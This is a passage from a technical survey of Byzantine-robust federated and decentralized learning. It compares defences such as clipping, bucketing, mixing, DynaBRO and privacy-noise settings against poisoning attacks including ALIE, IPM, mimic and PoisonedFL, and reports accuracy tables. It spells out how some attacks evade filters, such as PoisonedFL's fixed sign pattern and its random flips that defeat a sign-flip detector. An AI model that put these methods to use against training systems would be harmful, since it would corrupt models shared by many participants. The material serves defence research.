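*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) studied clipping without a server, where workers exchange models with their neighbours. Clipping radii from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results on a network of ten honest and two Byzantine workers. The paper still recommends setting a new radius each round from the distances between a worker's model and its neighbours' models, because this did well in every case.

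*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that the ideal clipping radius in the ClippedGossip analysis depends on knowing exactly which workers are honest. It is unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the radius is only estimated.

A fixed clipping radius τ gives no guarantee of the kind the robustness coefficient measures. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows this with a short example. All honest workers send 0, the reference point is 0, and the Byzantine workers send τ/2. These values are all within the radius, so the server clips nothing, and with 5 attackers out of 25 workers it returns τ/10. Because the honest workers agree exactly, any finite coefficient would require the server to return 0. Repeating the clipping step does not help.

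The radius must therefore shrink with the honest spread. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a rule related to centred clipping, with a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f). For 5 attackers out of 25 workers, the coefficient is 1, three times the lowest possible value, so the worst miss equals one honest spread. Krum's worst miss is between 1.2 and 2.8 honest spreads. The rule's guarantee requires fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine. This limit is much higher than a tenth but below the 11 out of 25 in the early tests.

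A server that processes each vector separately, for example as soon as it arrives, still needs outside information such as a reference point. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, prove that no robust aggregator can apply a fixed function to each vector and average the results. If all workers send the same vector, the rule must return it, so the function has to leave every vector unchanged, and the rule is then a plain average. In their experiments, Otsuka and colleagues again take the reference point from the previous round, and they limit its length so that past attacks cannot push it arbitrarily far away.

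## Limits of using the past: differing data, privacy noise and changing identities (2020–2026)

Averaging or adding up a worker's gradients over time exposes a steady bias only if honest workers agree apart from sampling errors, and if a Byzantine worker stays Byzantine long enough for its bias to accumulate. Both conditions can fail in practice. Different phones or hospitals hold different data, and honest workers may add random noise to protect that data. An attacker can also take over a machine halfway through training.

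### Disagreement that time-averaging leaves in place

Suppose 20 honest workers train a model with one parameter, x. Ten of them hold data for which the loss is (x − 1)²/2, and the other ten hold data for which it is (x + 1)²/2. The two groups' true gradients, x − 1 and x + 1, differ by 2 in every round, and the average loss is lowest at x = 0.

Let ζ² be the mean squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and the average of those gradients, so ζ = 1 here. The variance among the workers' momentum vectors is then

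ζ² + σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

where σ is the sampling noise in each worker's gradients. Raising β shrinks only the second term.

If five Byzantine workers join and behave exactly like the first group, 15 of the 25 workers favour x = 1. The table shows where the model settles if the server takes the median and σ = 2. The calculation assumes normal noise and many workers in the same proportions.

| β | Noise in each worker's vector | Model settles at | Excess loss |
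|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

Momentum makes this attack more effective. With fresh gradients, the noise makes the two groups overlap so much that the combined median is close to the mean. Once momentum has removed the noise, the median falls within the larger group. A plain average would settle at 0.2 for any value of β.

Accumulated records have the same problem. An honest worker with unusual data drifts away from the others in proportion to the number of rounds, as an attacker does, but SafeguardSGD's thresholds grow only with the square root of that number. Over a long enough window, the server would exclude the ten honest workers in the smaller group and keep the attackers.

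### The mimic attack and bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this weakness into an attack called mimic. The Byzantine workers pick one honest worker and all copy its vector in every round. Because the copied vector is a genuine gradient, a filter can't distinguish it from an honest submission by its content, but the copied worker's data count several times throughout training.

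Their remedy, bucketing, comes before the robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the vectors and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages the vectors within each group.
3. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the group averages.

In the example above, with s = 2 and no noise, about half the pairs contain one worker from each side and average to exactly x, so the median is usually x, the correct gradient.

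However, one Byzantine worker corrupts its whole group. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, pairing gives 13 groups, up to 5 of them corrupted. Groups of three would give only 9, and up to 5 corrupted groups could then be a majority.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested mimic on MNIST with those numbers of workers. In the runs with differing data, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest workers, so each worker had only one or two digits. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

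| Rule | Similar data | Differing data | Differing data, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The Mimic attack hardly affects a plain average, so most of the damage comes from the filters. Bucketing removes nearly all of the damage to the geometric median, but Krum still performs much worse. The theorem for Krum with bucketing requires that fewer than a quarter of the buckets contain a malicious worker, and here up to 38% could contain one.

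The filters also failed without any attacker. When a version of MNIST with some digits much rarer than others was spread unevenly over 20 honest workers, the median reached 80.4% accuracy and plain averaging reached 98.8%. Larger batches fix a similar failure caused by sampling noise, but they do not make these workers' gradients more alike.

ALIE and IPM also become stronger when workers' data differ, because both send malicious updates that fall within the spread of the honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against these attacks, and that adding bucketing helped under almost every aggregation rule. They recommended centred clipping for practical use, but the relocated attack came later, so they had not tested clipping against it.

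### An error that no record can remove

With bucketing and worker momentum, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

δζ² + √( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

leaving out constants and faster-shrinking terms. The second term is the one from the momentum theorem, and it vanishes with more training. The first does not, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of that order.

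To see why, suppose 20 of 25 workers have the loss μx²/2 and the other five have μ(x − a)²/2, with no sampling noise. If those five are Byzantine and have made up their data, the correct answer is x = 0. If five of the 20 are Byzantine instead, the honest workers' average loss is lowest at x = a/4. Every worker sends the same vectors in both cases, so the server can't tell the cases apart, even if it knows which worker sent each vector and keeps records for as long as it likes. The best compromise is x = a/8, where the excess loss is ζ²/(24μ), with ζ taken from the second case.

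A server could avoid the δσ²/μ limit for permutation-invariant algorithms by tracking workers, but tracking them does not avoid the δζ²/μ limit, which has the same form.

Karimireddy and colleagues get around this limit with a stronger assumption about the data. If the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once, all the honest gradients vanish at the same point, and attackers have less disagreement to hide in as training approaches it. The theorem requires the mean squared disagreement to be at most B² times the squared length of the true gradient, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the aggregation rule's guarantee. For δ = 0.2 and c = 1, honest gradients may differ from their average by only 0.29 of its length. Large networks may well fit everyone's data, but workers that each hold only one or two digits are unlikely to agree that closely during training.

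### Mixing each vector with its nearest neighbours

Random grouping can produce bad groups by chance, so *Fixing by Mixing* uses a fixed procedure instead, called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the two-group example without noise, the 15 vectors at x − 1 move to x − 0.5 and the ten at x + 1 move to x. The median then leads the model to 0.5 instead of 1, which cuts the excess loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

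If the original rule has robustness coefficient κ, mixing brings it to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

When the workers compute full gradients, the remaining squared gradient is then of order (f/n)ζ², which matches the lower bound. However, with 5 attackers out of 25, the factor in front of ζ² is 2, so the guarantee is worse than the original rule's. It can be better only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine.

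Mixing did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. The main MNIST test used momentum with β = 0.9 and very uneven data across 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives the highest accuracy (%) during training, averaged over five runs. Its last column gives the lowest result under five attacks, which also included reversed gradients and swapped labels.

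| Rule | Preparation | ALIE | IPM | Mimic | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | none | 10.2 | 10.3 | 86.8 | 10.2 |
| Krum | bucketing | 44.8 | 36.1 | 94.9 | 36.1 |
| Krum | mixing | 78.3 | 70.1 | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | none | 92.0 | 65.6 | 96.9 | 57.9 |
| Geometric median | bucketing | 39.8 | 44.7 | 97.7 | 39.8 |
| Geometric median | mixing | 81.3 | 75.3 | 97.2 | 75.3 |
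| Median | none | 68.7 | 19.5 | 64.0 | 19.5 |
| Median | bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| Median | mixing | 80.5 | 75.2 | 97.4 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 76.2 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| Trimmed mean | bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean | mixing | 79.0 | 79.9 | 96.0 | 79.0 |

Bucketing works well against mimic, an attack designed by bucketing's inventors, but it made three of the four rules worse under ALIE. The identical rows for the median and the trimmed mean suggest one reason. Averaging the 17 vectors in pairs leaves nine, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median, so the trimmed mean loses the benefit of averaging. Mixing keeps all 17 vectors, so the trimmed mean still has nine to average after trimming.

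Even with mixing, ALIE lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points on an easy dataset. The attackers used optimised versions of ALIE and IPM, so this test was harder than most earlier ones.

### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal the data behind them. Differential privacy limits this with random noise. Changing one training sample may change the probability of any output by at most a factor e^p, plus a very small allowance q, and a smaller p means stronger privacy. If the workers do not trust the server with their data, each must add the noise before sending its gradient. The standard method adds normal noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

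s = 2C/(b · p) · √(2 log(1.25/q))

where C is the greatest length a gradient may have and b is the number of samples per round. Over d coordinates, the noise has a length of about s√d.

Privacy noise widens the spread of honest workers' gradients, which lets attackers submit larger biases without standing out. The early proofs require this spread to be small relative to the gradient. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed that, with the noise included, this condition can hold only if the batch size grows with the square root of the number of parameters or the proportion of attackers shrinks. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, they estimated that the rule that averages the n − f most tightly packed vectors would need a batch of more than 5,000 samples per worker.

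They tested this rule against ALIE with z = 1.5 and IPM with ε = 0.1, using a model with only 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 workers were Byzantine. With 50 samples per round, training succeeded with either the privacy noise or an attack, but the two together clearly weakened the defence. With 500 samples, the defence worked despite both. With 10 samples, the noise harmed training even without an attack.

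In a follow-up later that year, Guerraoui and colleagues showed that no rule can meet the original condition once workers add any privacy noise, because the noise remains when the gradient vanishes. Their network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had 79,510 parameters, and they limited gradients to a length of 2. With p = 0.2 and MNIST's 60,000 images, their tighter noise formula gives each message noise of length 12 at 50 images per round and 1.7 at 1,000. In the harder tests, a private model under attack needed at least 1,000 images per worker to match the accuracy that a private model reached with about 50 when there were no attackers. With six of 15 workers running ALIE and p = 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with 1,500 images.

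These workers sent momentum with β = 0.99. Privacy noise is fresh in every round, so momentum averages it out as it does sampling noise, whereas differences in data remain. But more rounds reveal more about the data. By the simplest accounting, the values of p add up over the rounds. Both papers by Guerraoui and colleagues guaranteed privacy only for single rounds.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, traced the earlier pessimism to the condition itself, which is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. For privacy over the whole run and m samples per worker, they proved that the excess loss is at least of order

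d/(p²nm²) + (f/n)/(p²m²) + (f/n)ζ²

up to logarithmic factors. The outer terms are the separate costs of privacy and of robustness, and the middle one is the extra cost of having both. The first term is d/f times the middle one, so for large models the extra cost hardly matters. Allouah and colleagues matched this bound for strongly convex losses with worker momentum and a new rule, which averages the n − f vectors whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. With the median or geometric median, their upper bound has an additional factor d in the middle term.

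### Protecting a worker's whole dataset

A hospital may need to hide whether it took part in training, not just one patient's record. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study this stronger requirement, which limits how much the published results can depend on any one worker's entire dataset. They assume a trusted server that adds the privacy noise after aggregation, so the noise does not widen the spread of honest gradients in the current round. The attackers see only what the server publishes, whereas most of the early papers let them see every honest gradient.

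Xiang and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient must be at least of order

(f/n)ζ² + (1 + f/n) · dζ² · log(1/q) / (p²(n − f)²)

When a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, the privacy term is about 2.2 times what it would be without attackers. If the attackers make up a fixed proportion of the workers, the ByzULDP algorithm matches the bound for strongly convex losses, up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For neural networks, a gap remains between the two.

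The noise must hide the effect of replacing one honest worker's vector, so the server needs a rule whose output barely moves when that happens. Xiang and colleagues use the trimmed mean. With 250 attackers among 1,000 workers, their formula calls for noise 2.2 times as large as plain averaging needs. The server also mixes each incoming vector with its own last published aggregate:

β · (last aggregate) + (1 − β) · (worker's momentum)

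With server momentum, one worker's influence on a single update shrinks by the factor 1 − β, and so does the noise. Without it, the privacy term in the bound for neural networks grows with the number of rounds.

In tests with 1,000 workers, 250 of them Byzantine, each worker held data from two of the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping produced useful models, and the trimmed mean did better. The median and geometric median needed too much noise, because the bound on one worker's influence over them does not shrink as the number of workers grows.

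Xiang and colleagues also report that server momentum helps when there is no privacy noise, and suggest that it helps the filter by pulling the workers' vectors together. This cannot explain the benefit for the median, the geometric median or the trimmed mean, because the server pulls the Byzantine vectors in by the same factor, leaving the relative positions unchanged. Smoother updates are a more likely cause. The results under ALIE on MNIST were mixed, as the geometric median rose from 67.1% to 86.0% but the median fell from 38.9% to 21.6%.

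### Attackers that change places

The limit on permutation-invariant algorithms extends to every algorithm if the attacker can control a new random set of workers in each round. In the two-world proof, every worker would then occasionally send a large gradient, as in the honest world, so no worker's record would look suspicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues reply that an operator can register participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This stops an attacker from posing as someone else or as many workers at once, but it does not help when a registered machine starts out honest and is compromised later. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, list ordinary causes of such changes, including software updates that open or close a security hole and unreliable hardware in volunteer computing.

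Worker momentum is vulnerable because a worker's average still contains false gradients after the worker becomes honest again. At β = 0.99, a false contribution keeps half its original weight after 69 rounds. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that biases all the workers' averages at once with only about √T changes in which workers are malicious over T rounds.

### DynaBRO

Their own method, DynaBRO, averages many gradients within one round instead of across rounds:

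1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients at the current parameters. It averages all of them, and separately the first half.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' full averages, giving a(J), to their half averages, giving a(J−1), and to one gradient from each worker, giving a(0).
4. It updates the model with a(0) + 2^J · (a(J) − a(J−1)). If 2^J is larger than T, it uses only a(0).

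The multiplier 2^J exactly offsets the probability of drawing J, so in the expected update the intermediate terms cancel and only the aggregate from the largest batch remains. For 10,000 rounds, that batch has 8,192 gradients per worker, and the spread among honest workers is 0.011σ. Large values of J are rare, so each worker computes only about 13 gradients per round on average. However, the update is noisier, with a variance that grows with log T.

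A change of identity between rounds does no harm because nothing carries over, but a change during a round can corrupt one of the averages, and the factor 2^J then magnifies the error. DynaBRO therefore checks whether a(J) and a(J−1) are further apart than honest noise would explain. If they are, the server drops their difference and uses a(0).

Let D be the number of rounds in which identities change partway through, and V the greatest possible length of an honest error. The average squared gradient is then at most of order

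V · √((κ + 1/n)/T) + V²(κ + 1/n) · D/T

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is no larger than the first as long as D is at most of order √T, or about 100 rounds in 10,000 if constants are ignored. With more changes, convergence slows, but the error still tends to zero if D grows more slowly than T.

This is compatible with the impossibility result because the two results count rounds differently. In the lower bound, each worker computes one gradient per round, and the attacker can switch workers after each one. In DynaBRO, a round may contain thousands of gradients, and D counts only the rounds in which the attacker switches workers partway through, so D is zero even if the attacker picks new workers between every two rounds. An attacker that switches after every 100 gradients would disrupt roughly 7% of the rounds however long training lasts, so D would grow in proportion to T and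 the error would no longer disappear.

Dorfman and colleagues compared DynaBRO with momentum on MNIST, with the same total number of gradients for each. Eight of 17 workers sent reversed gradients, and the attacker chose a new set of workers every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable from K = 5 upwards. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked well at K = 20. This fits the number of rounds over which momentum effectively averages gradients, roughly 100 for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9.

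On CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers turned Byzantine at random for a fixed time and used the IPM attack during that time. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at any moment, but DynaBRO did much better when about a third were and attackers sometimes outnumbered honest workers. None of these experiments used the check on a(J) and a(J−1), so they did not test DynaBRO's protection against changes within a round.

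The method also requires an estimate of V, and all workers must have similar data. Dorfman and colleagues note that applying it directly when workers' data differ gives suboptimal bounds. A batch of 8,192 gradients removes nearly all of σ but leaves ζ unchanged.

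## Attacks that keep one direction over many rounds, and how hard defences are tested (2024–2026)

Small biases add up only if they keep pointing in the same direction. In both 2019 attacks, ALIE and IPM, the attackers compute a new vector each round without regard to the previous one, so whether their biases accumulate depends on how the formula's output changes during training.

### How steady ALIE and IPM are

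ALIE's shift has the same sign in every round because a standard deviation is never negative. Only the size of the shift changes, depending on the spread among honest workers. Some later papers subtract the shift instead of adding it, but the sign still stays the same from round to round. This constant sign is consistent with the cosine similarity of 0.94 that Özfatura and colleagues measured between successive biases.

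IPM's shift is −(1 + ε) times the honest mean, so it turns whenever the gradient turns. Take the one-parameter loss μx²/2 again, with curvature μ, and suppose Krum always selects the attackers' vector. Leaving out noise, the model follows

x(t+1) = (1 + γεμ) · x(t)

With γμ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the model moves 0.1% further from the minimum each round and doubles its distance in about 700 rounds. If noise carries it across the minimum, the push changes sign. Harm still builds up, because each wrong step lengthens the gradient, which makes the next wrong step longer. This stops once the gradient is too long for Krum to select the reversed vector. By the earlier estimate, with 11 attackers out of 25, that happens when the gradient is about three honest errors long.

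Under plain averaging, IPM with a small ε only slows training, so nothing accumulates over the rounds. IPM is therefore time-coupled only when it reverses the aggregate, whereas ALIE is time-coupled by design.

### Attacks that undo their own work

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argued that most existing attacks lose much of their effect because their pushes in different rounds cancel out. (The first author is Yueqi Xie, not Cong Xie, who wrote "Fall of empires".) They measured a flipping rate, the share of coordinates in a malicious message whose sign differs from the round before. A rate of 50% means successive messages have unrelated signs.

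They measured the flipping rate for two attacks, on MNIST with a trimmed mean and one fake worker for every five genuine ones. In the Fang attack, the attackers try to move the aggregate as far as possible from where the honest updates would have put it. In MPAF, the attackers push the model towards a fixed random model. MPAF's flipping rate was always above 35%. The Fang attack's was around 10% for nearly 1,000 rounds, during which the model had a large error. The rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

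A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a push of fixed size changes sign with probability p in each round, independently of what happened before, then after T rounds it has typically moved a parameter by

√(T · (1 − p)/p)

times its own size. For 1,000 rounds that is 39 at p = 0.4 and 95 at p = 0.1. A push that never changes sign moves the parameter by 1,000 times its size.

Xie and colleagues extend their conclusion to existing attacks in general, including ALIE, but they did not measure ALIE's flipping rate. That rate is probably low late in training, because they ran ALIE at a fixed 0.74σ, which keeps its message positive in any coordinate where the honest mean is above −0.74σ. Their measurement therefore does not conflict with calling ALIE time-coupled, but their general claim is too broad. They did not test IPM, whose message changes sign whenever the attackers' estimate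 of the gradient does. Near a minimum, noise dominates that estimate, so IPM's flipping rate should approach 50%.

| Attack | Direction of the push | Over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ALIE | every coordinate the same way | keeps its signs |
| IPM | against the current gradient | turns with the gradient |
| Relocated attack on centred clipping | sideways to recent progress | turns slowly |
| Fang | away from the honest aggregate | about 10% of signs flip at first, later over 40% |
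| MPAF | towards a fixed random model | over 35% of signs flip |
| PoisonedFL | a random pattern of signs, chosen once | keeps its signs |

### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues' PoisonedFL attack fixes the direction of the malicious updates and adjusts only their size. Before the attack starts, the attackers randomly choose whether to push each parameter up or down, and they keep those choices until training ends. If they see that the published model is not moving in the chosen direction, the server is probably filtering out their updates, so they make them smaller. They don't need to see the honest updates or know the server's aggregation rule.

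The tests used 1,200 genuine workers and 240 fake ones, with a random tenth taking part in each round. Each worker trained on its own data for a while and sent the total change in its parameters. Besides Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, there were five defences that are new here:

- Norm Bound shortens long updates and averages, like centred clipping with the reference point fixed at zero.
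- FLTrust weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on a small clean dataset.
- FLAME groups the workers' models by the angles between them and discards suspicious groups.
- FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of workers and lets them vote.
- FLDetector removes workers whose updates do not fit their own earlier ones.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, converted from error rates.

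| Defence | No attack | ALIE, 0.74σ | Fang | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.8 | 65.1 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 65.2 | 10.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 65.7 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Norm Bound | 65.0 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 65.2 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 11.2 |
| FLAME | 62.5 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 19.9 |
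| FLCert | 62.1 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 10.0 |
| FLDetector | 65.5 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 |

Across five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and rule, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. With only one fake worker for every 20 genuine ones, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

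ALIE had almost no effect here, even though its attackers could read every genuine update. With about 24 fake workers among the 144 in a round, the corrected formula gives a maximum z of only 0.23, so the chosen strength was not too low by that standard.

Under the median, accuracy was 65.7% with ALIE and 10.0% with PoisonedFL. This gap is puzzling, because both attacks keep the same signs from round to round and PoisonedFL can bias the median by no more than ALIE does in a round. If 24 of 144 workers send very high values, the median becomes the 72nd or 73rd of the 120 genuine values. For normally distributed updates this is about 0.25σ above their mean, and no attack can push it further. ALIE sends values 0.74σ above the mean, higher than 77% of the genuine ones, so it should already reach that limit.

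Steadiness alone can't explain that. The curvature of the loss may be one reason. ALIE raises all of a layer's weights together, and their effects on the next layer add up when the inputs are positive, as they usually are inside these networks. The loss then rises steeply, and the honest gradients soon counteract the change. The effects of a random mixture of increases and decreases largely cancel within a layer, so the honest gradients oppose it less and the same bias moves the model further. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the distances they report fit it. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the model trained with the median defence ended 709 units from its starting point under PoisonedFL and 25 units under ALIE.

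They also did not isolate the effect of keeping one direction. They tried six different random patterns, with similar results, but never had the attackers draw a new shared pattern in every round while leaving everything else unchanged. Özfatura and colleagues provide better evidence of this effect. In their test, ALIE became harmless to the trimmed mean when the attackers reversed its sign every other round.

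Attackers who sent enormous values in the fixed direction did about as much damage to the median, the trimmed mean and Norm Bound as those who sent small ones, because these rules themselves limit what gets through. Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole messages, resisted the enormous values much better.

### Would a record of past updates catch it?

The tests did not include worker momentum, SafeguardSGD or centred clipping with a moving reference point. FLDetector is the only one of the eight defences that uses a worker's history, and it treats consistency as a sign that the worker is honest. It classed every PoisonedFL attacker as benign.

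SafeguardSGD would use the same consistency as evidence against a worker, because a fixed direction makes that worker's total grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Xie and colleagues tried a related detector that counted how often each worker's signs flipped between rounds and flagged the group with the fewest flips. It caught the original attack. The attackers then flipped a small share of their signs at random in each round. Once that share passed about 8%, the detector found none of the attackers, and the attack still worked.

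Flipping 8% of the signs makes two successive messages differ in about 15% of their coordinates, but it weakens the attackers' push by only about 8%. Counting flips is therefore a poor substitute for adding up the vectors, since the sum would still contain the other 92%. It is an open question whether a threshold on sums would work in this setting. The genuine workers held different data, so their totals drift apart too, and each took part in only a tenth of the rounds. An attacker who can freely create fake workers can also replace any that are excluded. Xie and colleagues think their attack would be harder to mount among a few verified institutions, such as banks or hospitals.

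They also had the server shorten the model's total movement at the end of training. Accuracy improved but remained poor, because shortening the movement does not change its direction.

### A filter that kept the attackers' links

In *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (April 2026), Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues describe a clear case of bias building up inside a memory. Their network has no server. Each agent keeps its own copy of the model and a tracker, which is a running estimate of the average gradient over the whole network. Neighbours exchange both in every round.

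To protect itself, an agent shortens any message that is more than a set distance from its own vector. It also drops links to neighbours at random, and is more likely to drop a link the more that neighbour's model and tracker differ from its own.

Dezhboro and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 20 agents, four of them Byzantine. Each agent had four neighbours and its own mixture of digits. The table gives the average probability of keeping a link and the final accuracy in per cent. In the "Leak" version, the tracker loses 10% of its old content each round.

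| Attack | Links to Byzantine agents | Links between honest agents | Accuracy without leak | Accuracy with leak | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | 0.026 | 0.13 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 82.6 |
| ALIE | 0.33 | 0.21 | 5.9 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| IPM | below 0.004 | not reported | 84.2 | 86.7 | 84.6 |

Under ALIE, honest agents kept their links to attackers more often than their links to one another. This is probably because ALIE's vector can be closer to an honest vector than another honest vector is, which is also why Krum selected it.

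The leak saved the accuracy. Let e be the error that the attackers add to the average tracker in one round. Without a leak, the accumulated error s follows

s(t+1) = s(t) + e

and reaches 1,000e after 1,000 rounds. With the leak it follows

s(t+1) = 0.9 · (s(t) + e)

and never exceeds 9e. The tracker is a memory of past gradients, like worker momentum, but in its standard form old errors never fade from it. ALIE used that to push accuracy below the 10% of random guessing.

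Dezhboro and colleagues credit the combination of the leak and the shortening of messages. The version without the leak shortened messages in the same way and failed, so the leak was essential. They report no run with the leak alone. The shortening may have contributed little under this attack. If ALIE's vectors were closer to the honest agents than those agents were to one another, a distance limit loose enough for honest messages would rarely have affected ALIE's vectors.

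### What "robust to ALIE" has meant

Dezhboro and colleagues do not state z when describing these experiments, and papers that do state it use very different values. The table compares three of those papers. The last column shows how far the attack would move a plain average, measured in honest spreads.

| Test | Strength of ALIE | Byzantine workers | z from the corrected formula | Effect on a plain average |
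|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinovsky and colleagues | fixed at 0.1 | 5 of 25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Xiang and colleagues | from the formula | 250 of 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Xie and colleagues | fixed at 0.74 | about 24 of 144 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On a quadratic loss, the excess loss grows with the square of the bias, so the attack used by Xiang and colleagues would cause about thirty times as much excess loss as the one in the Muon experiments. The preprint's version of the formula would give Xiang and colleagues a z of 0.67 instead of 0.43, and they do not say which version they used. Malinovsky and colleagues call 0.1 a mild setting. Plain averaging did no worse than the geometric median under their attacks, so doing well against those attacks is little evidence that a rule is robust.

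An attacker can also search for the best strength. *Fixing by Mixing* did this for both ALIE and IPM in 2023. Xiang and colleagues did it only for IPM, choosing in every round the strength that moved the server's output furthest from the honest mean. They left ALIE at the strength given by its formula, so their results don't compare the two attacks on equal terms. Even so, without server momentum or privacy noise, the median reached only 38.9% on MNIST under ALIE, compared with 68.9% under IPM.

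The momentum setting also changes how large a shift a given z produces. When workers have similar data and β = 0.9, a shift of 0.1 times the spread of honest workers' messages is only 0.023 times the spread of fresh gradients. Malinovsky's and Xiang's papers both list a worker momentum coefficient of 0.1, but they define it differently. In Malinovsky's Muon paper it is the weight on the new gradient, so β is 0.9. In Xiang's it is the weight on the past, which leaves the noise in an honest worker's message at about 90% of its original size.

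More momentum can also make training less safe. Malinovsky and colleagues tested Muon against an attack that combines the two ideas from 2019. The attack shifts each coordinate by about 0.45 times the spread of the honest workers' values, against the sign of their mean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.4% without momentum, 82.7% at β = 0.7, 74.0% at β = 0.9 and 51.0% at β = 0.97. Reporting only one of these settings could make the same defence look strong or weak.

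### What a fair test would state

Researchers testing a defence should report the attack's strength as a multiple of the spread among honest workers, whether that spread is measured on fresh gradients or momentum, and how they chose the strength. They should give the number of Byzantine workers in each round, since the same strength z can be far beyond the formula's limit with 5 attackers out of 25 and within it with 11. They should also give the momentum weight, with its definition, and the batch size, because both affect the spread in which the attackers hide. The Muon experiments on CIFAR-10 used batches of 128 images per worker, while Xiang and colleagues used 20. Results for plain averaging under the same attack would show whether the attack does much harm without a defence.

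The description should also include what the attackers know and whether they adapt. In the theory of Xiang and colleagues, attackers see only what the server has published, but in the experiments the attackers use the honest workers' mean from the current round. Malinovsky and colleagues let one attacker test four candidate vectors against the server's rule. It did far more damage than their mild attacks, and they note that four candidates are far from an exhaustive search.

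A search for the largest error in each round can miss a more damaging attack whose smaller errors keep pointing the same way. On a flat loss, after 1,000 rounds, a steady bias of 0.1σ moves a parameter about ten times as far as a bias of 0.3σ whose sign is random in each round. Adaptive tests therefore have to measure an attack's effect on the model at the end of training, and include attacks that hold their direction at several strengths.
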